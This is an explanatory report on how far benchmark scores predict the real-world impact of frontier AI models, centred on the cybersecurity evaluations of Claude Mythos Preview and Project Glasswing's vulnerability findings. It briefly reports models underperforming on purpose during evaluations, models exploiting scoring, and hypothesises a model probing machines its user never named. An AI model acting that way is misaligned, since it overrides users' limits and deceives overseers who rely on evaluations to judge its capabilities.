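# Whether benchmark scores tell us what a new frontier AI model will do in the world

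## The steps between a test score and an effect on the world

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose systems of their day. When a company releases one, some readers see ordinary progress in its benchmark scores, while people who have used the model closely sometimes call it dangerous.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, scored by a fixed rule, that testers run on many models to compare them. Its scores are usually the first public evidence about a new model, because better evidence is slow to get. New models arrive from week to week, as *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) points out, while a large study of how much a model helps people do harm can take months. Most readers want to know about real-world impact, which is the change in outcomes outside the test (harm, benefit or output) that happens because the model exists and people use it.

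### From tasks to one number

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) splits a benchmark into a phenomenon, a task and a metric. In GSM8K, a widely used mathematics benchmark, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to give short answers to grade-school word problems, and the metric is exact match with the right answer. The score is the share of answers that match.

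That share also depends on how the testers ran the model. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of solving each task on any one try. If the testers average over tries, it scores 30%. If they give it five independent tries and count a task as solved if any try succeeds, it scores 83%. The score also depends on the harness, the software that gives the model tools, manages its memory and runs it through a task. Elicitation means getting a model to show the most it can do, through prompts, tools, budget and repeated attempts. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, describes its routine in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Its staff first choose a harness and repair spurious failures on a small development set. They then run each task in a larger test set six times and check whether the model earned any points by exploiting the scoring.

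METR reports the result as a time horizon, a unit it introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) because, it wrote, "the real-world meaning of benchmark performance remains unclear". For most tasks, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the work and uses the geometric mean of the times of their successful attempts as the task's length. For each model, it then fits a logistic (S-shaped) curve that gives the probability of success at each task length. The 50% time horizon is the length at which that probability is one half. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

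In a January post on the limitations of time horizons, METR (2026) described the horizon as the amount of serial human labour a model can replace at a 50% success rate. People often misread it as the time a model can work unsupervised. The human in the comparison resembles a new hire with no knowledge of the project, and the tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

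### From the score to the ability

A test score is linked to a model's effect on the world only through several steps. The effect depends on whether the score reflects the underlying ability, whether that ability leads to success under real conditions, how much the model adds to what its users could already do, how many users there are and what they aim to do, and what defences they meet.

In a hypothetical example, testers give a new model called Heron 40 simulated company networks. In each one, it has to reach a file on the innermost machine. Heron succeeds on 28 networks and scores 70%. Its predecessor succeeded on 24 and scored 60%.

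Some of that ten-point lead may come from contamination, the presence of a benchmark's tasks or answers in a model's training data. Suppose walkthroughs of eight of the networks were on the web when the developer trained Heron, and Heron solves all eight, while its predecessor solved five. On the other 32 networks, Heron solves 20 and its predecessor 19, so the lead shrinks to three points. Poor elicitation can instead make a score understate what a model can do. If the testers stopped every run after an hour, a user who allows ten hours might see Heron break into 34 of the 40.

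Even a clean, well-elicited score may measure something other than the ability the test's makers say it measures. A test's construct validity is the degree to which it measures that ability. The largest audit of construct validity is the Oxford-led review by Bean and colleagues. It began with 46,114 articles, none later than 2024, from six leading conferences in machine learning and language processing. A keyword search for benchmarks of language models narrowed these to 2,189, and a language model screened those down to 522. Then 29 expert reviewers read the remaining articles, kept 445, and answered 21 questions about each benchmark.

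Only 16.0% of the 445 articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and 53.4% offered any evidence of construct validity. Fewer than one in ten benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 31.2% of the articles compared their benchmark with a more realistic setting. Nearly half of the articles that defined their phenomenon relied on a contested definition. Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K a fairly good test of grade-school mathematics, but they are more doubtful when people treat a GSM8K score as evidence of logical reasoning in general. Models also do markedly worse on newly written questions of the same kind, probably because of contamination.

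The review leaves out benchmarks that companies publish without peer review, including many that appear in release announcements. Two reviewers who coded the same 46 papers had moderate agreement (a kappa of 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement). The 16.0% is the share of articles that checked whether differences between results could be chance, and an article could do this without any evidence that its scores predict events outside the test. The check still matters. The standard error on the ten-point difference between Heron and its predecessor is about 11 points if one treats the two results as independent samples of tasks, so the lead could easily be chance.

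### From the ability to success under real conditions

Predictive validity is the degree to which a score predicts an outcome outside the test. The broadest statement on it comes from the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which says that performance on tests before release "does not reliably predict real-world utility or risk". The report calls this an "evaluation gap". Over 100 experts, including nominees from more than 30 countries, contributed to the synthesis.

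Bengio and colleagues find that tests often overstate what a system can usefully do in practice, because they leave out much of the complexity of real work. They also warn that tests can understate how dangerous a model is. Models have become more likely to distinguish a test from real use, and in experiments some have performed below their ability during an evaluation, so a dangerous capability could go undetected. The evidence in their report stops before December 2025 and so predates every model released in 2026, but the argument doesn't depend on any particular model.

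In Heron's case the simulated networks are easier than real ones. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, says its own test networks are also easier, because they have no active defenders and don't penalize a model for actions that would set off an alarm. Suppose that Heron, despite its 70% score, gets into a real, monitored company network on only 2% of attempts. An attacker who doesn't care which company he breaks into could try 200 similar ones and have a 98% chance of at least one success, if the attempts are independent. Low reliability makes a model unsuitable for most honest uses, because the user needs a particular task done, but it is much less of an obstacle to someone who can keep trying elsewhere.

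A capability score also leaves out propensity, which is what a model tends to do rather than what it can do. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which researchers trained language models to sound warm. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, while their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models. If Heron tends to probe machines that its user never mentioned, it can do damage without any malicious person involved, and it would still score 70%.

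### From success to harm

Uplift is how much better people do a task with the model than with the tools they would otherwise have. A skilled criminal group that already breaks into 2% of its targets gains nothing in reliability from Heron's 2%. It may still gain a great deal. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) separates efficacy uplift (each attack succeeds more often) from volume uplift (attackers can launch more attacks) and target uplift (they can go after larger and better-defended victims). The same work builds its estimates from four factors, which multiply to give

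expected yearly harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success.

Heron illustrates how this formula works. Before its release, 50 groups each attack 40 companies a year and succeed 2% of the time, which makes 40 break-ins. After its release, Heron does most of the labour, so each group attacks 400 companies a year. At the same 2% success rate, that makes 400 break-ins. Harm rises tenfold even though the success rate, the only one of the four factors that a benchmark score resembles, stays the same.

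Access changes the result as much as ability does. If the developer gives Heron only to vetted companies, and none of the 50 groups obtains it, the number of break-ins stays at 40. Defences matter to a similar degree. If software makers use Heron first and repair enough flaws to cut the success rate from 2% to 0.2%, then 50 groups making 400 attempts each will again manage only 40 break-ins. The damage per break-in can matter more than all of these factors, since one break-in at a hospital supplier may do more damage than a hundred at small shops.

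The factors also affect one another. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) does a similar calculation, assuming that AI adds a fixed fraction to the existing volume of attacks. It then warns that the volume may come to depend on what AI can do rather than on how many attackers there are. In that case, a past count of criminal groups would be a poor guide to the number of attacks.

### Ranking, size of impact, and breaks from the trend

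A reader may use a score to judge which of two models is more capable, how large the new model's impact will be, or whether its release is a break from the trend. The same score can be good evidence on one of these questions and nearly useless on another.

Ranking models by ability depends on the fewest steps, since it requires only that the order of the scores match the order of the abilities, but even this can fail. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared how 56 benchmarks ranked 53 models, to check whether tests of the same concept put the models in the same order. For safety concepts, the agreement was often weak. Rankings on tests of different capabilities, such as reasoning and knowledge, often agreed as closely as rankings on tests of the same capability, so a high rank on a reasoning test may reveal little about reasoning specifically. One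 social bias benchmark ranked models more like the reasoning tests than like the other bias tests. The study compared rankings rather than scores, so it doesn't show how much better one model is than another.

The size of the impact depends on every step of the chain, so the ratio between two scores may not match the ratio between their effects. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and note that halving a toxicity score does not necessarily halve the harm. They propose multiplying the rate at which a model fails to refuse a kind of request by how common that request is in real use. In their data, Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, refused 97.8% of test requests about self-harm and 84.8% of those for sexual content, so it failed about seven times as often on sexual content. Sexual requests were also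 over a hundred times as common in the chat logs they used. By their formula, about one query in 110 would be a sexual request that the model answers, compared with about one in 90,000 for self-harm. (These results are recalculated, because two of the four products in the paper's table, including the one for sexual content, do not follow from the formula.) The formula measures only exposure, and one bad answer about self-harm may well do more damage than many sexual ones.

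Detecting a break from the trend requires a run of comparable earlier scores and a test with room left at the top. If Heron's predecessors scored 40%, 50% and 60%, a score of 70% is exactly on trend. A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the attainable maximum that it no longer separates them, and a large improvement in ability can then barely change the score. METR's tasks are close to this point. METR (2026) reported in March that its results had become more sensitive to choices of analysis, and that correcting one modelling mistake had cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20%, with a smaller effect on earlier ones. METR now calls any measurement above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

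A capability index avoids part of the problem by estimating one number per model from its scores on many benchmarks. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks and put Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, around seven months ahead of trend. But a seven-month lead in scores doesn't correspond to a fixed amount of harm. Epoch AI gives one reason, which is that an attacker has to find a weakness and also build an exploit, the code that makes use of it. Suppose a model finds weaknesses in 90% of targets but can exploit only 5% of those. It completes 4.5% of its attacks. A successor that finds weaknesses equally often but can exploit half of them completes 45%. A benchmark that tests only weakness-finding would give both models 90% and show no jump between them.

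Some of the disagreement about Mythos Preview comes from people answering different questions. Newport, in *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, argued that there was not yet evidence that the model had significantly changed the security problems language models were already causing, which is mostly a claim about the trend. Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model* reported Anthropic's position that the model was too dangerous to release publicly, which is a claim about impact. Both could be true, because models that improve at a steady rate can still reach the point where attacks that used to fail begin to work.

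## Claude Mythos Preview at release: one model, opposite readings of its scores

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. It gave access only to selected companies and open-source developers, under a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could fix their software before models of similar ability became common. Most other people had to judge the model from published scores. Over the next two months, analysts using such scores placed it anywhere from three weeks to seven months ahead of the existing trend.

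### What Anthropic and AISI reported in April

Anthropic's case rested mainly on searches of real software. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reported in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* that the model could find and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities (previously undiscovered flaws) in every major operating system and web browser when a user directed it to. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked it to produce a working attack overnight and had one in the morning. Outsiders could check little of this, because over 99% of the flaws had no patch yet and Anthropic therefore withheld the details. It published cryptographic fingerprints of some of those details so that it could later prove it had held them.

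The starkest comparison came from a test on the web browser Firefox. An older Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found crashes in Firefox's JavaScript engine, and Anthropic built the test from 50 categories of them, with five trials per category. In each trial, the model had to turn a crash into an attack that runs the attacker's code. Mythos Preview succeeded in 181 of 250 trials (72%). Opus 4.6 had earlier succeeded twice in several hundred attempts.

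The test environment left out the browser's process sandbox, a barrier that confines an attacker who has taken over one page. For that reason, *Against credulous AI hype*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls it misleading to quote the 72% figure as the rate at which the model turns a browser bug into serious harm. Almost every successful run also used the same two bugs, according to Anthropic's own analysis. When the testers removed those two, Mythos Preview still beat the older models, but across both versions of the test it exploited only four distinct bugs, compared with one for Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview still ranks above Opus 4.6 despite these limits, but the 72% can't be used as a success rate against a real browser.

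The gap looked smaller on public benchmarks. Cybench is a set of 40 capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must break into a target and retrieve a hidden string. Anthropic ran 35 of them ten times each, and Mythos Preview solved every one on every attempt. On CyberGym, a benchmark of 1,507 past vulnerabilities, it scored 83%, compared with 67% for Opus 4.6.

UK AISI tested the model independently. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports a 73% success rate on expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, averaged over five runs of up to 50 million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes). No model could complete tasks at that level before April 2025. AISI also tested it on The Last Ones, a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to take over, which AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours. With 100 million tokens per attempt, Mythos Preview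 took over the whole network in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model.

Mythos Preview never completed Cooling Tower, a network modelled on industrial control systems, but it got stuck in the ordinary IT part, so its failure is weak evidence about its skill with industrial equipment. It was still making progress on the networks when its tokens ran out, so a larger budget would probably have raised its scores. Neither network had active defenders. AISI therefore concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended company systems once given network access, and could not say how the model would fare against good defences.

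### How an index turns scores into months

An analyst who says that a model is so many months ahead of trend has usually combined many benchmarks into a capability index. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. It resembles item response theory, which, as Epoch AI explains, educational testers developed to compare students who had sat different exams. The method assumes that

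score = σ(α × (C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

C is the model's ability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. If they are equal, the predicted score is 50%. The slope α is larger when the tasks are closer in difficulty. If they are all about equally hard, scores rise sharply from near zero to near the maximum as ability passes that level.

A computer then searches for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the known scores. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Two models can be compared even if nobody ran them on the same test, as long as other models' scores connect the tests. The scale is arbitrary, because adding the same amount to every ability and every difficulty doesn't change the predicted scores. Epoch AI sets the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, and 150 to GPT-5.

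To convert a lead from points to months, the analyst draws a line through the best models' values over time. If the line rises 15 points a year and a new model is 2 points above it, the line would reach that model's value 1.6 months later (2 ÷ 15 × 12), so the model is 1.6 months ahead. Such small leads are hard to measure. Epoch AI puts GPT-5.5 Pro, which OpenAI released in April 2026, at 161.7, with an interval from 159.0 to 164.9. At 15 points a year, that interval is almost five months wide.

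By the same formula, saturation can hide a jump in ability. With a slope of 1, gaining one unit of ability moves a model from 50% to 73% on a benchmark of matching difficulty, but a model that already scores 95% rises only to 98%. On the scale of Ho and colleagues, the best models gained 0.55 units a year, so one unit is nearly two years of progress and a seven-month lead would be about 0.32 units. At the same slope, that lead would lift a score from 50% to 58% in the middle of the range, but only from 95% to about 96% near the top, where a few faulty tasks could obscure the gain.

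All of this depends on the assumption that ability is one number. Ho and colleagues admit that this is false and adopt it for simplicity. In their data, Claude models do better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse than predicted on a benchmark that uses images. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds that the size of the gaps between models on such an index comes from the modelling assumptions, as it does with IQ.

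### Estimates from three weeks to seven months

Anthropic published its own version of the index, covering about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. It fitted the trend only to its own best models and found that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.86 to 4.3, depending on where it placed the bend in the trend line. The error bars were wide because most of the benchmarks were too easy for Mythos Preview. *Over eight months of progress in two*, a post on the forum LessWrong, took the result as a sign that Anthropic had made half a year's normal progress in two months, and asked whether a faster trend had begun.

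In May, the Point Estimate newsletter's *How good is Mythos?* reached nearly the opposite conclusion. It read Anthropic's chart as showing a lead of 5 to 7 months, but objected that the chart left out every other company's models. Its three slightly different estimates of Mythos Preview's value on Epoch AI's public scale put the model between one and two months ahead of the trend across all companies. The ranges around those estimates ran from one month behind the trend to 4.5 months ahead.

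For cybersecurity, the newsletter worked directly from public tests. It fitted a trend to the best earlier scores on each test, refitted it many times on resampled data to see how much it varied, and calculated how far Mythos Preview was ahead of the trend. With the tests pooled, Mythos Preview had a median lead of 0.75 months, and the 90th percentile was only 2.6 months. GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released to the public a few weeks after the Mythos announcement, was 1.36 months ahead of the trend.

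Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of claims about rapid AI progress, made a related argument the same month. METR had just published a time horizon for Mythos that alarmed many readers. Marcus replied in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that the model was "not actually far off trend" on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a broader measure. He cited a chart by the writer Ramez Naam that had already drawn objections in April. According to Zvi's *Claude Mythos #3*, Naam had converted Anthropic's index to Epoch AI's scale and found a break in the trend for Claude models, but no acceleration once other companies' models were included. Claude had gone from well below OpenAI's models to slightly above them. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, questioned whether the conversion was meaningful.

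Zvi thought it did, but he thought Mythos Preview should be compared with earlier Claude models. Those models had scored low on this index because of weaknesses that Mythos Preview probably shares, so catching up with OpenAI despite those weaknesses is a break from Claude's own trend. This is a good reason to expect more of the next Claude model, but a weaker reason to think that the whole field has sped up. Naam's comparison is better for judging the field. Neither comparison settles the dispute about cybersecurity, because a model can be close to the trend in general ability and far above it in one skill.

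Zvi also relays an objection from the blogger Scott Alexander, who considered the progress in hacking mostly continuous. Cybench scores had climbed from 17% to 100% over eighteen months, and anyone can make steady progress look sudden by choosing a test that only registers success above a high bar. Such a test has a steep slope in the formula, and with a slope of 4, one unit of ability can raise a score from 12% to 88%. Zvi answered that the tasks above the bar are sometimes the ones that matter.

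In June, Epoch AI published the Cyber-ECI, an index built only from cybersecurity benchmarks. Its estimate for Mythos Preview was far higher than the newsletter's.

| Estimate | Trend drawn through | Mythos Preview, months ahead | GPT-5.5, months ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's index, general ability (as the newsletter read it) | Anthropic's models | 5 to 7 | not included |
| *How good is Mythos?*, general ability | all companies' models | 1 to 2 | not estimated |
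| *How good is Mythos?*, cybersecurity | all companies' models | 0.75 | 1.36 |
| Epoch AI, cybersecurity | all companies' models | 7 (90% interval 3 to 13) | 2 to 3 (90% interval 1 to 5) |

### Why the cybersecurity estimates differ

The two cybersecurity estimates are compatible for GPT-5.5, since the newsletter's 90th percentile for that model was 4.8 months. They barely overlap for Mythos Preview, where the newsletter's 90th percentile of 2.6 months is below the lower end of Epoch AI's interval. A general difference in statistical method would probably have shifted the estimates for both models, so the cause is probably something specific to Mythos Preview.

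The two analyses partly assessed different versions of Mythos Preview. Developers save checkpoints, or working copies, as they train a model. Epoch AI points out that some testers had an early checkpoint, while the Glasswing partners received a stronger one in April. AISI's first results came from an earlier checkpoint. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, reports that a newer one completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10, the same as the early Mythos Preview. With only ten attempts each, two equally good models would often differ by as much as 6 to 3. People who called Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 equal in early May interpreted the scores they could see fairly, but some of those scores came from a weaker checkpoint than the one Anthropic's partners were using.

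Interpretations of the scores also depended on how close a benchmark was to saturation. *How good is Mythos?* called CyberGym its strongest evidence against a large jump, because Mythos Preview's 83.1% was on the trend line and just above GPT-5.5's 81.8%. The newsletter considered the benchmark unsaturated. Epoch AI put the maximum achievable score at 95%, since about 5% of the descriptions are too vague to identify the right bug, and suspected that the real maximum was lower. The instructions don't make it clear that only the described bug counts, and models allowed to use any bug cause a crash over 95% of the time.

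The estimated difference in ability depends heavily on the assumed ceiling. With a maximum score of 95% and a slope of 1, the formula converts the 1.3-point gap between the two models into 0.12 units of ability. If the true maximum were 85%, the same gap would be 0.54 units, more than four times as much. Scores this close to a benchmark's ceiling can't support a confident claim that two models are equal.

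AISI had the same problem with its own tasks. In February it had estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete 80% of the time was doubling every 4.7 months. AISI found that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both substantially exceeded that trend. To get a usable number, it had to limit each model to 2.5 million tokens per task. Even then, Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks on every run, and GPT-5.5 solved five of the six on every run. AISI could not tell whether the two models were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

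Two harder benchmarks came out in May. One of them, *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026), contains 898 real vulnerabilities in ordinary programs, the Linux kernel (the core of that operating system) and V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser. A model receives a description of the bug and an input that triggers it, and has two hours to develop an attack that runs unauthorised code. In the main runs, with standard defences switched off, Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 tasks, GPT-5.5 on 120, its predecessor GPT-5.4 on 54 and Opus 4.6 on 15. GPT-5.5 did better than Mythos Preview on the Linux kernel, with 22 successes to 12.

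*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) tests models on 41 bugs in V8 with the defences left on. It checks for 16 separate capabilities, from reaching the faulty line of code to running arbitrary code, rather than recording only success or failure. All models used the same harness and had 300 turns, each with a round of thinking and one tool call. Mythos Preview managed to run arbitrary code on 18 of the 41 bugs. GPT-5.5 did so on none in that harness, but it came close on one and succeeded on that bug when it used OpenAI's own command-line tool.

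The same two models score 157 and 120 on one benchmark, and 18 and 0 on the other. The benchmarks have different targets and limits, but the defences probably explain much of the contrast. Both models can often exploit an unprotected program, but getting past a modern browser's protections was just within reach of Mythos Preview and just beyond GPT-5.5. Scott Alexander's warning applies here, because counting only whether a model completes the last step exaggerates the difference in underlying ability. Epoch AI avoided much of this problem by using the average share of the 16 capabilities that each model reached.

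The new results are not fully independent, because Anthropic itself ran Mythos Preview on both benchmarks, as Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) disclose in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*. Lee and Brumley did check the results and transcripts for theirs. According to Epoch AI, much of the seven-month lead comes from these two benchmarks, along with AISI's simulated networks and SCONE-bench, a test of attacks on smart contracts (programs that hold cryptocurrency) that Anthropic helped develop and ran. Epoch AI entered a SCONE-bench score of 100% for Mythos Preview because Anthropic had written that the model exploited every vulnerability tested. But that statement referred to an updated set of 12 exploits, while the other models' scores appear to come from the original 405 contracts. The mismatch probably inflates Epoch AI's estimate somewhat, though three other benchmarks also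 showed large jumps.

### Budgets and prices

How the budget is set also affects the comparison. AISI gave every model the same number of tokens, but *How good is Mythos?* noted that GPT-5.5's tokens cost only a quarter to a fifth as much as Mythos's. It argued that GPT-5.5 might do substantially better if each model had the same amount of money to spend.

Lee and Brumley reject limits on cost because cost reflects the provider's prices as well as the model's ability. They also reject limits on time, because a provider's servers may be slow that day, and they point out that the number of turns models completed within ExploitGym's two-hour limit varied about eightfold. Mythos Preview averaged 102 minutes per task there and GPT-5.5 averaged 70, so the time limit probably held Mythos Preview back more. Limiting turns is sensible for measuring ability. But attackers have to pay for the model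 they use, so the cheaper model may be more dangerous in their hands on any target that both can break. On the hardened V8 bugs, a lower price is little help if the model almost never succeeds.

The estimates in months have a similar weakness because they date models by different events. The newsletter dated other models from their public release but Mythos Preview from its announcement, and the model was still not on general release four weeks later. Companies often show their models to partners weeks before release, so dating all models by the same event would reduce Mythos Preview's lead.

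### Finding a flaw and exploiting it

Nearly all of these scores measure how well a model exploits a known weakness rather than how well it finds new ones. ExploitGym supplies a description of the weakness and an input that triggers it, ExploitBench supplies the patch that fixed the bug, and the Firefox test supplied crashes that another model had found. In CyberGym, the model gets a description of the flaw and has to cause a crash, which tests neither open-ended search nor a complete attack. In June, Epoch AI knew of no unsaturated benchmark for finding vulnerabilities in source code.

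Anthropic's boldest claims about discovery therefore had no score that outsiders could compare across models. The number of flaws a search finds depends on both the model and the amount spent. Carlini and colleagues found the most serious of their flaws in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, after a thousand runs that cost just under $20,000. The successful run cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. Without an equally expensive search by an older model, it is hard to tell how much of the result is due to Mythos Preview. The steep rise in flaws that Glasswing partners reported that spring is ambiguous for the same reason, because their spending rose too.

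The nearest thing to a controlled comparison is an internal Anthropic test on open-source programs. Carlini and colleagues ran each model once on each of about 7,000 entry points and graded the worst crash it caused on five levels. Opus 4.6 and the smaller Sonnet 4.6 each produced roughly 250 to 275 crashes at the two lowest levels, and Mythos Preview produced 595, about twice as many. Mythos Preview also reached the highest level, full control of the program, ten times, while the older models never did. The result comes only from Anthropic, and the amount spent on each model may have differed even though the number of runs was the same.

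Other evidence also suggests a smaller advance in discovery. Epoch AI reports that the security company AISLE claims even some small open models recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased, although recognising a flaw is easier than searching a whole codebase for it. Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at discovery and that Mythos Preview's main advantages were raising fewer false alarms and better identifying which flaws are serious. Building exploits helps with both, because a working exploit proves that the flaw is real.

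### What the scores supported in April and in June

At release, the scores clearly placed Mythos Preview above Anthropic's earlier models, especially in building exploits. They did not establish a break from the trend across all companies, but they could not have done much to rule one out either, because Cheng and colleagues say that no public exploit benchmark was hard enough at the time. Readers in April who wanted to believe in a large jump had to rely on Anthropic's account of flaws it could not yet disclose and on a Firefox test without the full browser defences. Those who dismissed the jump as hype were relying on benchmarks that would have shown little of it.

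By June, there was good evidence that Mythos Preview had a lead in building exploits. The lead appeared on two new benchmarks with different rules, and in AISI's testing a newer checkpoint completed a network that no earlier model had. The size of the lead remained uncertain, with an interval of 3 to 13 months even before allowing for the SCONE-bench mismatch. There was still little evidence of a comparable lead in discovery. AISI had not yet tested the model on a network with active defenders.

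The June evidence also weakens one of the sceptics' better arguments. Some had argued that the fear about Mythos Preview must be exaggerated, because GPT-5.5 was as capable and its public launch had led to no cyber catastrophe. The two models are close enough on unprotected programs for GPT-5.5's launch to be informative. But GPT-5.5 almost always failed against a hardened browser, where Mythos Preview often succeeded, so GPT-5.5's launch is weak evidence about what a general release of Mythos Preview would have done.

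## What happened after Mythos Preview: flaws found, flaws fixed, flaws exploited

The warnings of April 2026 predicted that models like Mythos Preview would find serious flaws faster than people could fix them, and that attackers with such a model would break into far more systems. The record up to late November supports the first prediction fairly well. It contains much less evidence about the second, because Anthropic still limited the Mythos models' full cyber abilities to vetted organisations.

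### What organisations with access reported

*Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's progress report of 22 May, states that the company and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Most partners had found hundreds each. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the web's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious, and its staff thought Mythos Preview raised fewer false alarms than human testers do. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6. The latest release from Palo Alto Networks, a security company, contained more than five times as many patches as usual.

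The partners' statements, which Epoch AI collected in June, were favourable but more qualified. Mozilla ranked the model with elite security researchers but said the model had found no new classes of flaw. Palo Alto Networks said less than three weeks of work had matched a year of penetration testing (authorised attempts to break in), but it credited frontier models in general, including OpenAI's.

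Anthropic's scans of open-source software are easier to check. Mythos Preview flagged 23,019 possible flaws in more than 1,000 projects and rated 6,202 of them high or critical in severity. Six outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, examined 1,752 of those. They judged 90.6% to be real flaws, but confirmed only 62.4% as high or critical. Anthropic applied that second rate to all 6,202 and projected nearly 3,900 high or critical flaws, which assumes the 1,752 are typical of the rest.

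Maintainers, the people who look after open-source projects, agreed even less with the model about severity. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that tracks which flaws attackers use, looked at findings that both Claude and a maintainer had rated. Claude put 91.5% of them in the top two severity grades, while the maintainers put 51.3% there. The model seems much better at recognising a real flaw than at judging how severe it is.

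By October the totals were far larger. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, and that Anthropic's own scans found another 5,500 up to October. More than 33,000 of these were serious. According to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti*, the partner figures come from only 33 organisations. Anthropic expects the true total to be at least five times higher, but the organisations that answered its survey may be the ones that found the most flaws.

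Nobody can confirm a number like that from public records. Software makers and researchers worldwide published about 30,000 CVEs (publicly catalogued vulnerabilities) between April and July, less than a quarter of what 33 organisations say they found. Most of the partners' flaws must be in private code or in online services whose owners fix them without a public notice, or must still be awaiting disclosure.

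### curl, and the objection that nobody can check

Mythos Preview's best-known disappointing result came from curl, a code library for transferring data and one of the most heavily audited codebases in the world. The model reported five flaws, but curl's lead maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, accepted only one, which was of low severity. He saw no evidence that the model found more problems, or more advanced ones, than the tools he had used before.

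Epoch AI concluded that earlier AI scanners had already found what Mythos Preview could find in curl. The scan would have had the same result if curl had few flaws left, but later reports make that less likely. In October Anthropic launched OSS Scanner, a free service that sends findings from its strongest models to maintainers without human review. According to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), curl had published its responses to 34 of these reports by November. It had rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity, and not yet assessed nine. Unless all six confirmed flaws are in code written since Mythos Preview's scan in the spring, that scan missed at least one.

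Anthropic now claims that 94.2% of assessed findings are real. At curl, where nobody filtered the reports first, about a quarter of the reports that received a verdict were vulnerabilities. curl is an unusually hard case, so the usual rate for unfiltered reports is probably between those two figures.

In June, the security writer Bruce Schneier welcomed the discovery of the flaws but called it "weird" that almost none had a patch, and said that Anthropic's refusal to release details was a big problem (*Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, 2026). He also wrote that it was "just not true" that Mythos was better at finding flaws than other models. A reader, Chris Drake, replied that Schneier couldn't know this without the data he complained of not having. Drake was right about that, but Schneier's complaint about secrecy is still valid. Anthropic is withholding details because of the lack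 of patches, and that reason gets weaker every month.

### How many flaws reached maintainers, and how many got fixed

By May, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75. Another 827 confirmed flaws had not yet been written up. Anthropic gave three reasons why most of the reported flaws remained unpatched: most reports were still within the 90 days that maintainers usually get before publication, some patches are released without notice and so are not counted, and maintainers were overloaded. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down.

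The first explanation no longer holds. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of its open-source findings, which VulnCheck has followed. Cloud Security Alliance's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported an early count of 97 fixes from 1,596 disclosures. Between September and 2 November, the ledger's count of fixes rose from 202 to 217, while the number of findings rose from 26,153 to 37,966.

VulnCheck compares the 217 fixes with all 37,966 findings and calls the result a "staggering failure". But most of those findings are candidates that nobody has checked, and maintainers can't fix flaws that haven't been reported to them. In September only about 9.8% of findings had reached a maintainer, so the fixes in the ledger were about 8% of the flaws reported. That is still poor, but it is ten times the rate for all findings.

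The ledger probably undercounts fixes too. In September Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 findings patched, about twice the ledger's figure, and Garrity could not reconcile the two. His separate count of CVEs credited to Anthropic had reached 442 by November, though some of those may have been found without Mythos Preview. The true number of fixes may therefore be over 400.

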